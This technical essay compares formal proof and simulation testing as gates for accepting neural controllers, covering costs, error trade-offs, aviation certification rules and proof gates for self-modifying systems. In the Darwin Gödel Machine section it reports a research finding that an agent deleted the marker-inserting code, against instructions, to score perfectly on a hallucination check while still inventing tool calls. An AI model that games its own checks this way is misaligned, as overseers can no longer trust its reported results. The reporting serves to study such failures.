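Before a verifier can start, someone has to express the system in a form it accepts. The competition's problem sets show how much adaptation this can take. One set is based on a database index that uses a tree of small networks, where the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Most verifiers couldn't easily handle that switch, so the designers trained one larger network to replace the tree, but a proof about the replacement doesn't apply to the original. In another set, on power grids, the specification needed sines and cosines that the file format didn't support, so the designers built the grid's equations into the network. A new version of the format, introduced in 2026, allows nonlinear conditions and properties of several networks at once, which should make some of these workarounds unnecessary.

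The classic figure for human effort comes from seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof for about 8,700 lines of C code had taken around 20 person-years. About 11 of these went into the proof itself and the rest into reusable tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2.2 person-years. People guided that proof step by step, whereas a neural network verifier searches for proofs automatically. For a neural controller, most of the human work therefore goes into the model, the specification and the verifier's settings.

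AI could take over much of the proving, even if it is unreliable, because a small, trusted checker can reject every wrong proof. The 2026 competition offers indirect evidence of how much labour AI can save. Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding assistant in two months, settled only 56 fewer problems in the main track than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. But writing a verifier is a different task from proving software correct, so this result is weak evidence of how much of seL4's 11 person-years an AI could have saved. ARIA's eight projects on production-grade software and hardware may provide more direct evidence. An AI-written verifier also adds checking work, because its verdicts are only as reliable as its code unless it produces proof logs.

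The specification is harder to delegate. Sakano and colleagues wrote their safety rules in plain language and translated them into temporal logic themselves, though they cite recent work that uses language models for the translation. A proof checker can't detect a bad translation, such as the missing brackets in the office robot's rule, so someone who knows what the rule is for still has to read the translation. Someone also has to compare the physics model with measurements.

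### The break-even point

Let F be the extra cost of preparing a model and specification for proof, beyond what simulation needs anyway. Let v be the cost of one proof attempt, s the cost of one simulated run and K the number of candidates. Proof costs the same as simulation when

F + K · v = K · s · ln(K/α)/p

Solving for p gives the failure rate at which the two costs are equal:

p* = K · s · ln(K/α)/(F + K · v)

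If the engineer needs to support a failure rate below p*, proof is cheaper.

Take some invented but plausible prices. Preparing the model takes half a year of an engineer's time and costs $100,000. A core costs 4 cents an hour, so a million runs of 0.1 seconds cost $1.11. Each proof attempt uses 25 core-hours, or $1. For 100 candidates and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, ln(K/α) is 7.6 and the totals are:

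| Failure rate to support | Simulation | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.84 | $100,100 |
| 1 in a million | $840 | $100,100 |
| 1 in a billion | $840,000 | $100,100 |

Proof and simulation cost the same at a reliability target of about one failure in 120 million. Simulation costs far less for ordinary targets, and proof costs less for extreme ones.

The break-even point changes a lot when costs change. If a detailed simulator needs 100 seconds per run instead of 0.1, break-even moves to one failure in 120,000. If the team uses the same model for 10,000 candidates, it moves to about one in 800,000, because the $100,000 is spread over more of them. Rare-event sampling reduces the number of runs, which moves break-even the other way, toward rarer failures. Failed proofs hardly affect it here, since even if only half the attempts succeed, each accepted policy costs $2 in computing instead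 of $1.

Model error often matters more than these prices. Suppose both methods use the same equations, which predict the wrong outcome for one real trip in 10,000. Neither method can then support a claim that the real failure rate is much below one in 10,000, and simulation can reach that limit for about $8. Paying $100,000 more for a proof makes sense if the model is accurate enough for the extra precision to matter, or if the policy must be safe from every starting state, including rare ones and those an adversary might choose.

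### Why engineers look for failures first

Most teams try to make a policy fail before they try to prove it safe, so they seldom rely on proof or simulation alone. If a policy fails in 20 per cent of situations, random simulation needs five runs on average to find a failure, which takes half a second. A proof attempt on the same policy can take hours and may end in "unknown", and an engineer learns much less from that result than from a failing run.

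The saving is easy to estimate. Let b be the share of candidates that are unsafe and h the share of those that the search exposes. Searching first saves time on average if

time for the search < b · h · time for a proof attempt

If half the candidates are unsafe, the search exposes 80 per cent of the unsafe ones, and a proof attempt takes an hour, then the search saves time overall as long as it takes less than 24 minutes per candidate.

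Reluplex's longest successful search for a violation took 11 hours. It found an input for which an ACAS Xu network gave advice that conflicted with the original table, a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed.

Several tools in the 2026 competition follow this order. NNV simulates a fixed number of inputs, and if none breaks the property, it tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where possible. SuperSimple, the baseline tool that doesn't branch, also searches for a violation first. It found 1,007 violations, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. At least on these problems, simple methods are thus much better at finding failures than at proving their absence, so methods that need more computation are best saved for candidates for which the search finds no violation.

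The runs from such a search don't count towards the sample-size formula. The formula assumes random, independent situations, but a falsifier chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones. A thousand failed attempts to break a policy are encouraging, but an engineer who wants to claim a failure rate has to draw a fresh random sample.

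## Weighing the two errors when choosing a gate

Some candidate policies withstand every attempt to make them fail but have no proof. A test gate accepts these policies, while a proof gate rejects them. Which gate is better depends on how often each one errs and how serious each kind of error is.

### The expected loss of a gate

Let q be the share of candidates that are safe, δ the gate's false acceptance rate, and τ the share of safe candidates that the gate accepts, which is 1 minus its false rejection rate. Let A be the loss from accepting an unsafe policy and R the loss from refusing a safe one. The expected loss per candidate is

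(1 − q) · δ · A + q · (1 − τ) · R

plus the cost of checking, which the following example leaves out. All its numbers are invented. A team submits 10,000 candidates, of which 9,000 are safe and 1,000 unsafe, so q is 0.9.

| Gate | δ | τ | Unsafe policies accepted | Safe policies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test gate | 0.02 | 0.99 | 20 | 90 |
| Proof gate | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 5,400 |

The test gate rejects a few safe policies because simulators have faults, like the one that produced unavoidable crashes in the highway study. The proof gate's false acceptance rate is slightly above zero because of rounding errors and bugs in the verifier.

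Choosing the proof gate prevents 19.9 unsafe acceptances and causes 5,310 extra false rejections. It therefore has the lower expected loss only if A is more than 5,310/19.9, or about 267, times R. In general, with subscript 1 for the test gate and 2 for the proof gate, the condition is

A/R > q/(1 − q) · (τ₁ − τ₂)/(δ₁ − δ₂)

The next table shows how large A/R has to be for other values of q and of the proof gate's τ:

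| Share of candidates that are safe | τ = 0.40 | τ = 0.80 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 90% | 267 | 86 | 18 |
| 99% | 2,935 | 945 | 199 |

The ratio rises with the share of safe candidates, because the proof gate then has fewer unsafe candidates to block and more safe ones to wrongly reject. A team that gets better at training safe controllers therefore gains less from a proof gate, unless its controllers also become easier to prove safe.

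The proof gate is worth using only if A/R exceeds 266.8. Raising the gate's τ from 0.40 to 0.80 cuts this threshold by two-thirds, whereas lowering its δ from 0.0001 to zero only cuts it to 265.5. An engineer who wants to lower the threshold should therefore reduce false rejections first. Better tests would raise it. If the test gate's δ were 0.002 instead of 0.02, A would have to exceed about 2,800 times R.

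Engineers seldom know τ exactly, but a range is often enough. In the earlier batch of 1,000 candidates, further work on the refused policies gave a false rejection rate of between 54 and 67 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, the required ratio is between about 240 and 300. If A is 10 times R or 10,000 times R, the choice is clear without a better estimate.

The two losses are harder to estimate. A should be estimated for the unsafe policies that get through the gate, and those that pass a test gate tend to fail rarely. A policy that fails on one trip in 10,000 will usually pass a test of 3,000 runs. If it then makes a million trips, it will fail about 100 times unless someone withdraws it sooner, but if it makes only 100 trips on a test track, it will probably never fail. R depends on what happens after a refusal. It is small if the engineer can simply submit another candidate, or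 if the refused policy can still run behind a shield with a proved fallback controller.

### Why a sound gate has no threshold to slide

Many gates have an adjustable threshold. Sakano and colleagues, for example, let a regulator weight each rule by its importance and combine the results of the observed runs into one safety score. To use that score as a gate, the regulator would have to choose a minimum, and raising it would refuse more unsafe policies but also more safe ones. A test of the cruise controller could require the gap to stay at least 3 metres more than the required distance in every simulated run. This would catch some unsafe policies that came close to the limit in those runs without crossing it, but it would also refuse safe policies that come within 3 metres of the limit.

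A sound verifier does not allow this trade. Suppose it can prove only that the cruise controller's margin, D − 1.4v − 10, never falls below −0.5 metres. This proves D ≥ 9.5 + 1.4v, which is weaker than the required D ≥ 10 + 1.4v. An engineer who accepted every policy with a bound above −1 would therefore be changing what the policy has to satisfy.

Changing a proof gate's settings can reduce false rejection, either by spending more or by proving a weaker claim. A longer time limit costs more but doesn't weaken the claim. Its benefit per candidate is q · R times the increase in τ. If R is $10,000 and one more hour on 64 cores costs $2.56 and raises τ by 0.01, the benefit is $90. The benefit shrinks as the remaining candidates get harder to verify.

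Adding a second sound verifier and accepting whatever either tool can prove also leaves the claim intact, because neither tool can prove anything false in the model. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how the aircraft maker Dassault-Aviation tried this on flight control software. One tool proved about 85 per cent of a few hundred assertions about the code, and another proved the rest. However, with two tools, a bug in either one can let an unsafe policy through.

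The remaining settings weaken the claim:

- **The starting set.** In the 2026 competition, CORA could prove the CartPole controller safe only for 2.6 per cent of the original box. A gate that accepted this proof would need some other assurance that the system starts inside the smaller box.
- **The disturbance bound.** In the highway study's rule, a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs a gap of 37.5 metres if the car in front may brake at 6 m/s². If the engineer assumes at most 5 m/s², a gap of 22.5 metres is enough. More policies pass, but some of them would hit a car that brakes at 6.
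- **The required certainty.** A verifier can add up the probabilities of the starting states it failed to settle, which gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. For the taxiing aircraft with one control decision per second, it settled 90 per cent of the cells. If every cell is an equally likely starting point, the failure probability is at most 10 per cent. An engineer can choose any limit here, but the claim then depends on how often each starting state occurs, as it does in a simulation test.

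To compare such settings fairly, the engineer has to count errors against the original specification. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 unsafe candidates fail only when the car in front brakes harder than 5 m/s². A gate that assumes braking never exceeds this limit could accept all 50, giving it a false acceptance rate of 5 per cent, which is worse than the test gate's.

It also matters whether the engineer chooses the settings before or after seeing the gate's result. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review of methods for the laboratory's accelerators and industrial plants, Fink, Adiego and colleagues note that safety engineers, control engineers and formal methods experts often have to revise a specification several times before it is precise and valid. Revising the specification after the gate rejects a candidate is reasonable if the specification was wrong.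 But if a team keeps loosening it until a favoured candidate passes, the team's opinion of that candidate in effect decides the result.

### The argument for accepting only proved policies

For some systems, a simple rule seems better than a calculation: where a single unsafe acceptance is intolerable, accept only proved policies. The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. Accepting one unsafe policy would do more harm than the benefits of safe policies could make up for.
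2. A gate that accepts unproved policies will sometimes accept an unsafe one.
3. A gate that accepts only proved policies will not.
4. Refusing a safe policy does no comparable harm.

The second network in the highway study passed its tests but was unsafe, which is good evidence that a gate that accepts unproved policies can let unsafe ones through.

The claim that a proof gate never makes this mistake holds only in the mathematical model, so the argument works for very large losses but not for unlimited ones. If the premise about harm uses "intolerable" to mean an unlimited loss, any false acceptance rate above zero makes the expected loss unlimited too, and only a gate that refuses everything would be good enough. In the invented example, refusing everything has an expected loss of 0.9R per candidate. The proof gate is the best of the three choices only when A is between about 267 and 36,000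 times R, and above that range refusing everything is better.

The premise that refusal does no comparable harm is the easiest to attack, because refusing a safe improvement can lead to deaths. Suppose that current controllers cause 100 deaths a year and a safe new one would halve that number. Each year of refusal would then lead to 50 avoidable deaths. With the invented error rates and R equal to 50 deaths, the proof gate is better only if an unsafe acceptance would cause more than about 13,300 deaths.

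A defender of the rule can reply that refusal usually means delay. If the team finds a proof, or trains a provable replacement, within three months, R falls to 12.5 lives and the break-even point to about 3,300. The defender can also question the estimate of 50 lives, since it probably rests on the same tests that the rule treats as unreliable. Both replies have some merit, but neither shows that the harm from refusal is negligible. The rule also favours whatever is already in use, which may never have been formally proved safe.

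The argument is therefore strongest when doing nothing is safe, as with a laboratory machine that can stay switched off, and weakest when the system in use is already killing people. It also considers each acceptance in isolation, but a system that repeatedly replaces its own policy risks a false acceptance every time.

### Gates in series

An engineer can also require each candidate to pass both gates. If the gates err independently, their acceptance rates multiply. In the example, the pair accepts 0.02 · 0.0001, or two in a million, of the unsafe candidates and 0.99 · 0.40, or 39.6 per cent, of the safe ones. Adding the test to the proof gate prevents 0.098 unsafe acceptances per 10,000 candidates and causes 36 more false rejections, so it is worthwhile when A is more than about 367 times R.

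The gates will not err independently if the test runs in a simulator built on the same equations as the proof, because a wrong equation can let an unsafe policy through both. Tests on the real machine are more likely to catch what the proof missed, as happened when the mathematically certified drone controller flew in front of a fan.

Accepting candidates that pass either gate is a poor compromise. If the errors are independent, this rule accepts 99.4 per cent of safe candidates and 2.01 per cent of unsafe ones, almost the same as the test gate alone. The proof becomes useful if proved policies get more freedom than those that passed only the test, for example public roads instead of a closed track, because the unproved policies then run where A is smaller.

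### Proof and tests in aviation software

Civil aviation grades software by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) down to level D (minor) and level E (no safety effect). The standard DO-178C sets out the evidence a manufacturer needs, with a strong emphasis on verification. It appeared in late 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which allows proofs to replace some tests.

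Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus has replaced unit tests with formal proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes down the conditions each function's inputs must meet and the conditions its outputs must then meet. Once the code is written, a proof tool tries to show that the function meets this description for all permitted inputs. This takes less effort overall than unit testing, partly because it makes maintenance easier.

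Airbus proves properties of small functions for every permitted input, but it still tests the assembled software. The requirements for the software as a whole are in ordinary language, which a proof tool can't use. The tests also cover timing and hardware, and look for errors that arise when the functions run together on a real computer. Because the proofs concern the source code, engineers separately check that the compiler preserves the proved properties in the machine code.

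Test engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests run, which can reveal missing tests, inadequate requirements and code that serves no requirement. This measure doesn't apply to proofs, so DO-333 instead requires the manufacturer to justify every assumption behind a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send, and to show that the requirements specify an output for all input conditions. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement.

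People also have to look for code that serves no requirement. A formal tool could do this without too many false alarms only if it missed some cases, which would make it unsound. DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools, so it uses human review where no sound tool is practical.

NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* are meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the supplement. They show what evidence theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation can each provide for the same flight guidance system. Abstract interpretation calculates with sets of values, as many network verifiers do.

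### Aviation rules for machine learning

These methods assume that people write requirements first and then write code to meet them, but a network's weights don't correspond to individual requirements. Measuring how much of a network the tests have run doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

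The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules before it approves many applications, and is exploring formal methods as one way to comply with those rules. In a 2023 report on their ForMuLA project, EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can help check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, and found that the tools still need to scale better.

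EASA also expects the deployed network to run on hardware and software consistent with the environment the manufacturer validated. After any change, the manufacturer has to work out which checks to repeat. This addresses the danger that a network's behavior changes when a computer rounds or adds numbers differently.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed network itself, including its expected error and its sensitivity to changes in the input. These requirements again call for both kinds of evidence. A verifier can prove a limit on sensitivity, but the expected error depends on how often each input occurs, so it has to be estimated from data.

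The European rules are unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March. As of 10 September 2026, it had not published its responses. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will adapt these standards to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, and to operations with no human user present. Comments closed on 12 August.

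The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which both regulators could adopt. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft and gives a new target date of 31 December 2026.

Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the first edition would cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also planned to accept no networks at first at levels A and B, where an unsafe acceptance would do the most harm. It cited limited experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods. Under that policy, even a sound proof would not get a level A network approved.

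EASA also planned to restrict its first approvals to networks trained offline on labelled examples. That excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of gaps in the joint standard for those controllers, due on 30 June 2027.

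## Proof gates for systems that modify themselves

EASA expects a manufacturer that changes an approved network to work out which checks it must repeat. A system that modifies itself could propose thousands of changes to its program or weights, and a gate would have to accept or reject each one, often with no person involved. The idea that such a system needs proofs goes back to a design in which every change requires a proof.

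### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. A problem solver acts in the world, and a proof searcher looks for useful changes to the whole program. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u. This is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of new code and an attempted proof, and the machine runs the new code only after it has proved

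u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep running the current program)

The right-hand side covers everything the current program might do later, including finding a better change. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls every such change globally optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent. The new code may replace any part of the program, even the proof searcher.

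A proof of this kind is usually much harder to find than the proofs in earlier sections, because the Gödel machine compares two entire futures, whereas the cruise controller's specification concerns 5 seconds of driving. Some comparisons are still easy. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove the change worthwhile without calculating either utility. Changes to what a neural network has learned rarely allow such a short argument.

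A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Sometimes the proof would take too long, and sometimes none exists, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore never change, even if many good changes are available.

Its gate also checks whether a change is useful, not whether it is safe. If the utility function leaves out some kind of harm, the machine can correctly prove that a change that causes that harm is useful.

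### Benchmarks in place of proofs

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. The best-known system that followed, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tests each change on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial.

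Their system is a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. It rewrites its own Python code, while the language model stays fixed. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks and joins an archive if it still runs and can still edit code. The system picks the next version to modify from this archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring.

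After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, which uses existing Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent's changes to itself included a tool that replaces one passage of a file instead of the whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

The gains also carried over to conditions not used in the selection. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, twice as much as the original agent. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent. These results are good evidence of real improvement in coding, but the benchmarks did not measure safety. Zhang and colleagues relied on isolated environments, time limits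 and human monitoring to keep the system safe.

The archive mattered because progress was uneven. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a gate that required a higher score at every step would have ended that lineage. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, since its utility function includes future results, but it would first have to prove that later gains would outweigh the loss.

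Later systems have moved further in this direction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are. In Hyperagents, another successor, the system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Searching for the gate's mistakes

A system that generates many candidates and keeps the high scorers will also keep some that scored well because of errors in the test, some of which are due to chance. Suppose 80 versions of an agent would each solve 40 per cent of tasks in the long run, and each attempts 60 tasks. A typical score will be off by about 6 percentage points, and the best of the 80 will probably score around 55 per cent. Testing the winner on new tasks exposes such chance errors. Zhang and colleagues tested their most promising SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks,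 and a rise from 20 to 50 per cent is far too large to be luck.

New tasks don't help if the test has a systematic gap. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agent's language model from inventing tool calls and their results. They inserted special markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the checking program counted the tool call as invented.

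One version earned a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checking program had nothing to detect even though the invented tool calls continued. The agents could not see the checking program while they modified themselves, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when they could. Another version reached 1.67 without cheating, so selecting by score would have favored the version that had not solved the problem.

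A search can exploit a bug in a verifier in the same way. Two verifiers produced false proofs for networks with average pooling. A self-modifying system that kept every network those verifiers accepted could have accumulated unsafe ones that use average pooling, even if no one had designed an attack.

When safe candidates are rarer, a larger share of the policies a proof gate accepts are unsafe, even if its error rates stay the same. The hypothetical gate from the previous section accepts 40 per cent of safe candidates and one in 10,000 unsafe ones. If 90 per cent of candidates are safe, about one accepted policy in 36,000 is unsafe. If the search tries bolder changes and only one candidate in 1,000 is safe, about one accepted policy in five is unsafe.

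### How risk adds up over many decisions

Let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate at step n. If the errors are independent and every proposal is unsafe, the probability of never accepting one is

(1 − δ₁) · (1 − δ₂) · (1 − δ₃) · …

If the gate accepts each unsafe proposal with a constant probability of 0.001, it has a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 1,000, and it almost certainly accepts at least one of 10,000. The risk stays limited only if the acceptance rate falls fast enough from one proposal to the next for the sum of the rates to be finite. For example, the rates δₙ = 0.05/[n(n + 1)] add up to 0.05, so the probability of ever accepting an unsafe proposal is at most 5 per cent.

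Refusing everything also keeps the sum finite. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore adds a second condition, using TPRₙ for the share of safe proposals that the gate accepts at step n. This is 1 minus the false rejection rate. The two conditions are

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

The second condition is meant to ensure that the system never stops accepting changes. Scrivens argues that a gate that classifies proposals by their features can't meet both conditions in any practically relevant case, but that a gate based on proof can. He concludes that for self-modifying systems "verification-based safety will be mathematically required". The argument and the experiments meant to support it appear in a single-author preprint.

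### The bound on classifiers

The classifier sees a summary x of each proposal. Let P⁺ be the distribution of x among safe proposals and P⁻ its distribution among unsafe ones. The ratio ℓ(x) = P⁺(x)/P⁻(x) measures how much more common x is among the safe ones. If the gate accepts the set A of summaries, then

δ = ∫ dP⁻ over A

TPR = ∫ ℓ dP⁻ over A

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals of products, gives for any α > 1

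TPR ≤ (∫ ℓ^α dP⁻)^(1/α) · δ^(1 − 1/α)

The first factor integrates over all summaries, so it doesn't depend on the gate. Calling it C and writing β for 1 − 1/α, one gets

TPR ≤ C · δ^β

Suppose that x is a single number with a bell-curve distribution in each group, and that the two averages lie one standard deviation apart. With α = 2, C is about 1.65 and β is ½. A gate that accepts one unsafe proposal in 10,000 can then accept at most 1.65 per cent of safe ones. (The best possible classifier does worse still, at 0.33 per cent.)

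The result about endless sequences follows from the bound. If δₙ is at most c/n^p for some p > 1, then TPRₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^(pβ). A large enough α brings β close enough to 1 that pβ also exceeds 1. If C is finite for that α, both sums are finite and the gate eventually stops accepting anything.

This leaves out rates that shrink more slowly than every such power but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n · ln² n). Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may satisfy both conditions at these rates. It does with bell curves, so the theorem doesn't rule out classifiers altogether. The accepted changes then become rarer but never stop.

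For finite runs, Scrivens calculates the most that any classifier can achieve over N steps when its false acceptance rates add up to B. For bell curves with separation Δ, measured in standard deviations, the limit is

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a million steps, B = 1 and Δ = 1, the limit is 87 accepted proposals. Scrivens contrasts this with 500,000 for a verifier, which assumes that the verifier can prove half of the proposals safe. Both figures count acceptances as if every proposal were safe.

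The limit depends heavily on the separation, as the same formula shows for other values:

| Separation Δ | Most acceptances in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
| 4 | about 226,000 |
| 5 | about 597,000 |

At a separation of 5, a classifier could accept more proposals than the verifier. Which one accepts more therefore depends on how much information the gate has about each proposal and how many of the safe proposals the verifier can prove safe.

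### The ball gate

To show that proof can meet both conditions, Scrivens uses a very simple gate. An engineer starts with a controller whose weights θ₀ are known to be safe in a set of scenarios, and measures its margin m, the smallest distance to any obstacle in those scenarios. The engineer also needs a Lipschitz constant L, such that changing the weights by a total distance s moves the robot's path by at most L · s. The gate accepts new weights θ if

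‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L

The proof is that the path moves by less than L · (m/L) = m, which is too little to reach an obstacle. The accepted weights form a ball around θ₀, so this proof covers many networks in the same scenarios. The verifiers in earlier sections instead prove one network safe for many inputs.

The main example in Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, is a network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. Dividing the margin of 0.326 by the estimated Lipschitz constant L, 44.57, gave the ball a radius of 0.0073. Checking a proposal took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for simulating it.

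Within one ball, the gate can accept proposals forever, which satisfies the second condition. But the system never moves further than m/L from where it started, so infinitely many acceptances can still produce very little improvement. Scrivens searched for better weights inside one ball and improved performance by 2.95 per cent, using 95 per cent of the radius.

To go further, the system has to choose a new centre, run another full safety check on it and draw a new ball around it. With ten balls in a row, performance rose by 10.4 per cent. The fast distance check reduces the number of full safety checks to one per ball.

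### Proof or information

The bound applies only if the two distributions overlap, meaning that any set of summaries that occurs among safe proposals also occurs among unsafe ones. This is plausible when the summary leaves out a lot. One summary in the experiments reduces the 240 weights to 13 numbers, such as the sizes of the weight matrices, and a safe and an unsafe controller could easily have the same 13 numbers.

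The bound imposes no limit if the gate has access to all the weights and safety is a fixed function of them. In that case, no safe controller has the same weights as an unsafe one, so a perfect rule exists and C is infinite.

The ball gate is itself such a rule. It classifies each proposal by a single number, the distance from θ₀, which it compares with a threshold. If L is correct, some safe proposals, but no unsafe ones, are closer to θ₀ than m/L. The distance distributions of safe and unsafe proposals therefore don't overlap in the sense the theorem requires for classifiers to fail, and the ball gate succeeds only for this reason.

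Even if a rule perfectly separates safe proposals from unsafe ones, a gate is useful when nobody knows the rule or when it takes too long to compute for every proposal. Scrivens, answering an objection in advance, argues instead that such a rule would be an error-free oracle and nobody would need a gate.

The experiments support this reading. Scrivens compared the ball with three gates based on methods from safe reinforcement learning. When these gates could run all the simulations that defined safety, two of them rejected every unsafe proposal without needing a proof. Their acceptance rates for safe proposals added up to 37 and 78.

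The 18 classifiers that failed are weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear. Some of them took all 240 weights as input, so overlap can't explain their failure. One deep network classified its 1,000 training examples perfectly, but in later tests its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true acceptance rates to 66. The two sums would be equal for a gate that accepts at random, so the network had learned very little that applied to new proposals. The standard classifiers also kept their usual thresholds, so their false acceptance rates stayed roughly constant. Any gate with a constant rate above zero violates the first condition, whether or not the theorem is true.

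The theorem therefore distinguishes partial from full information, not classification from proof. Proof is still valuable because it can show that a whole region contains no unsafe controllers without anyone having to simulate each one. A classifier trained on examples might accept the same region, but the engineer would have no comparable reason to trust it.

### The ball gate in experiments

The ball had zero false acceptances, but it rejects practically every change of the size Scrivens first tried. Scrivens generated these changes by adding a random number with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight, and about 19 per cent of them kept a safe controller safe. But a typical change had a total length of 0.155, about 21 times the radius of the ball. Scrivens puts the share that the ball accepts below one in a million, and the theory's formula gives less than 10⁻²⁶⁰ for a ball of this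 size.

Scrivens therefore made the changes about 30 times smaller, and the ball accepted all 500 proposals. If every proposal fell inside the ball and the bound was right, none was unsafe. The false acceptance rate is then undefined, because there were no unsafe proposals to accept, and a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. The large advantage over classifiers is based on comparing the ball on these tiny changes with classifiers on larger ones.

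Most of the runs also used an estimate of L. For the main example, Scrivens tried about 300 changes to the weights and multiplied the largest observed effect by 2.5. That is a reasonable precaution but not a proof, because an untested change might have a larger effect. Bounds calculated from the equations gave much smaller balls:

| Weights | Estimated radius | Calculated radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
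| 84 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 | 7 |
| 240 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 | about 13 |
| 17,408 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 | about 770 |

Scrivens calls the guarantee unconditional for these smaller balls. The method calculates how sensitive the starting controller's paths are to its weights, but the brief derivation doesn't explain how this covers every other controller in the ball. A cruder bound in the same appendix, based on Grönwall's inequality, is about 29 times as large for a network with 240 weights, so using it would shrink the ball accordingly.

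A test with a simulated robot arm and two circular obstacles showed the difference between an estimate and a proof. Each run used ten balls in a row. Four of the five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had 6 in 400 checks. (The reported average of 1.4 per run would imply 7 in total.) False acceptances can't happen with a correct L and a safe centre. In the run that Scrivens shows in detail, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 because better performance brought the arm closer to the obstacles.

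In the experiment without obstacles, the arm counted as safe if its average reward was at least −20. Its margin nearly doubled over ten balls as its reward rose. Scrivens concludes that improvement made the system safer, but the safety check measured how well the arm did its task, not whether it could hit anything.

The specification for the 240-weight robot was also narrow. The margin came from 100 fixed pairs of start and target positions, and a full safety check simulated 15 runs. Even with a perfect value of L, the guarantee covers only the scenarios in the set. An engineer could do better by first using the methods described earlier to prove a margin for a whole box of starting states, and then drawing the ball.

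### The language-model runs

Scrivens also applied the ball gate to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model. Training changed about 1.26 million added parameters over 200 steps. Each step that left the current ball triggered a full safety check, which tested the model on a set of prompts. With 10 prompts, 158 steps stayed inside the ball and the other 42 passed the check. With 50 prompts, 151 steps stayed inside, and 20 of the remaining 49 failed the check. The final model scored 0.98, and Scrivens counts it as unsafe.

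A system that starts safe and accepts only safe changes can't end up unsafe, so either the model failed the 50-prompt test from the start or the gate accepted an unsafe change. Scrivens nevertheless describes the guarantee of zero false acceptances as independent of the safety test.

The method is poorly suited to this safety test because the share of prompts a model passes can jump as its parameters change continuously, so no finite Lipschitz constant can bound it. One can bound how much the network's numerical outputs change, but even a small change may be enough to alter the next word, and with it the answer.

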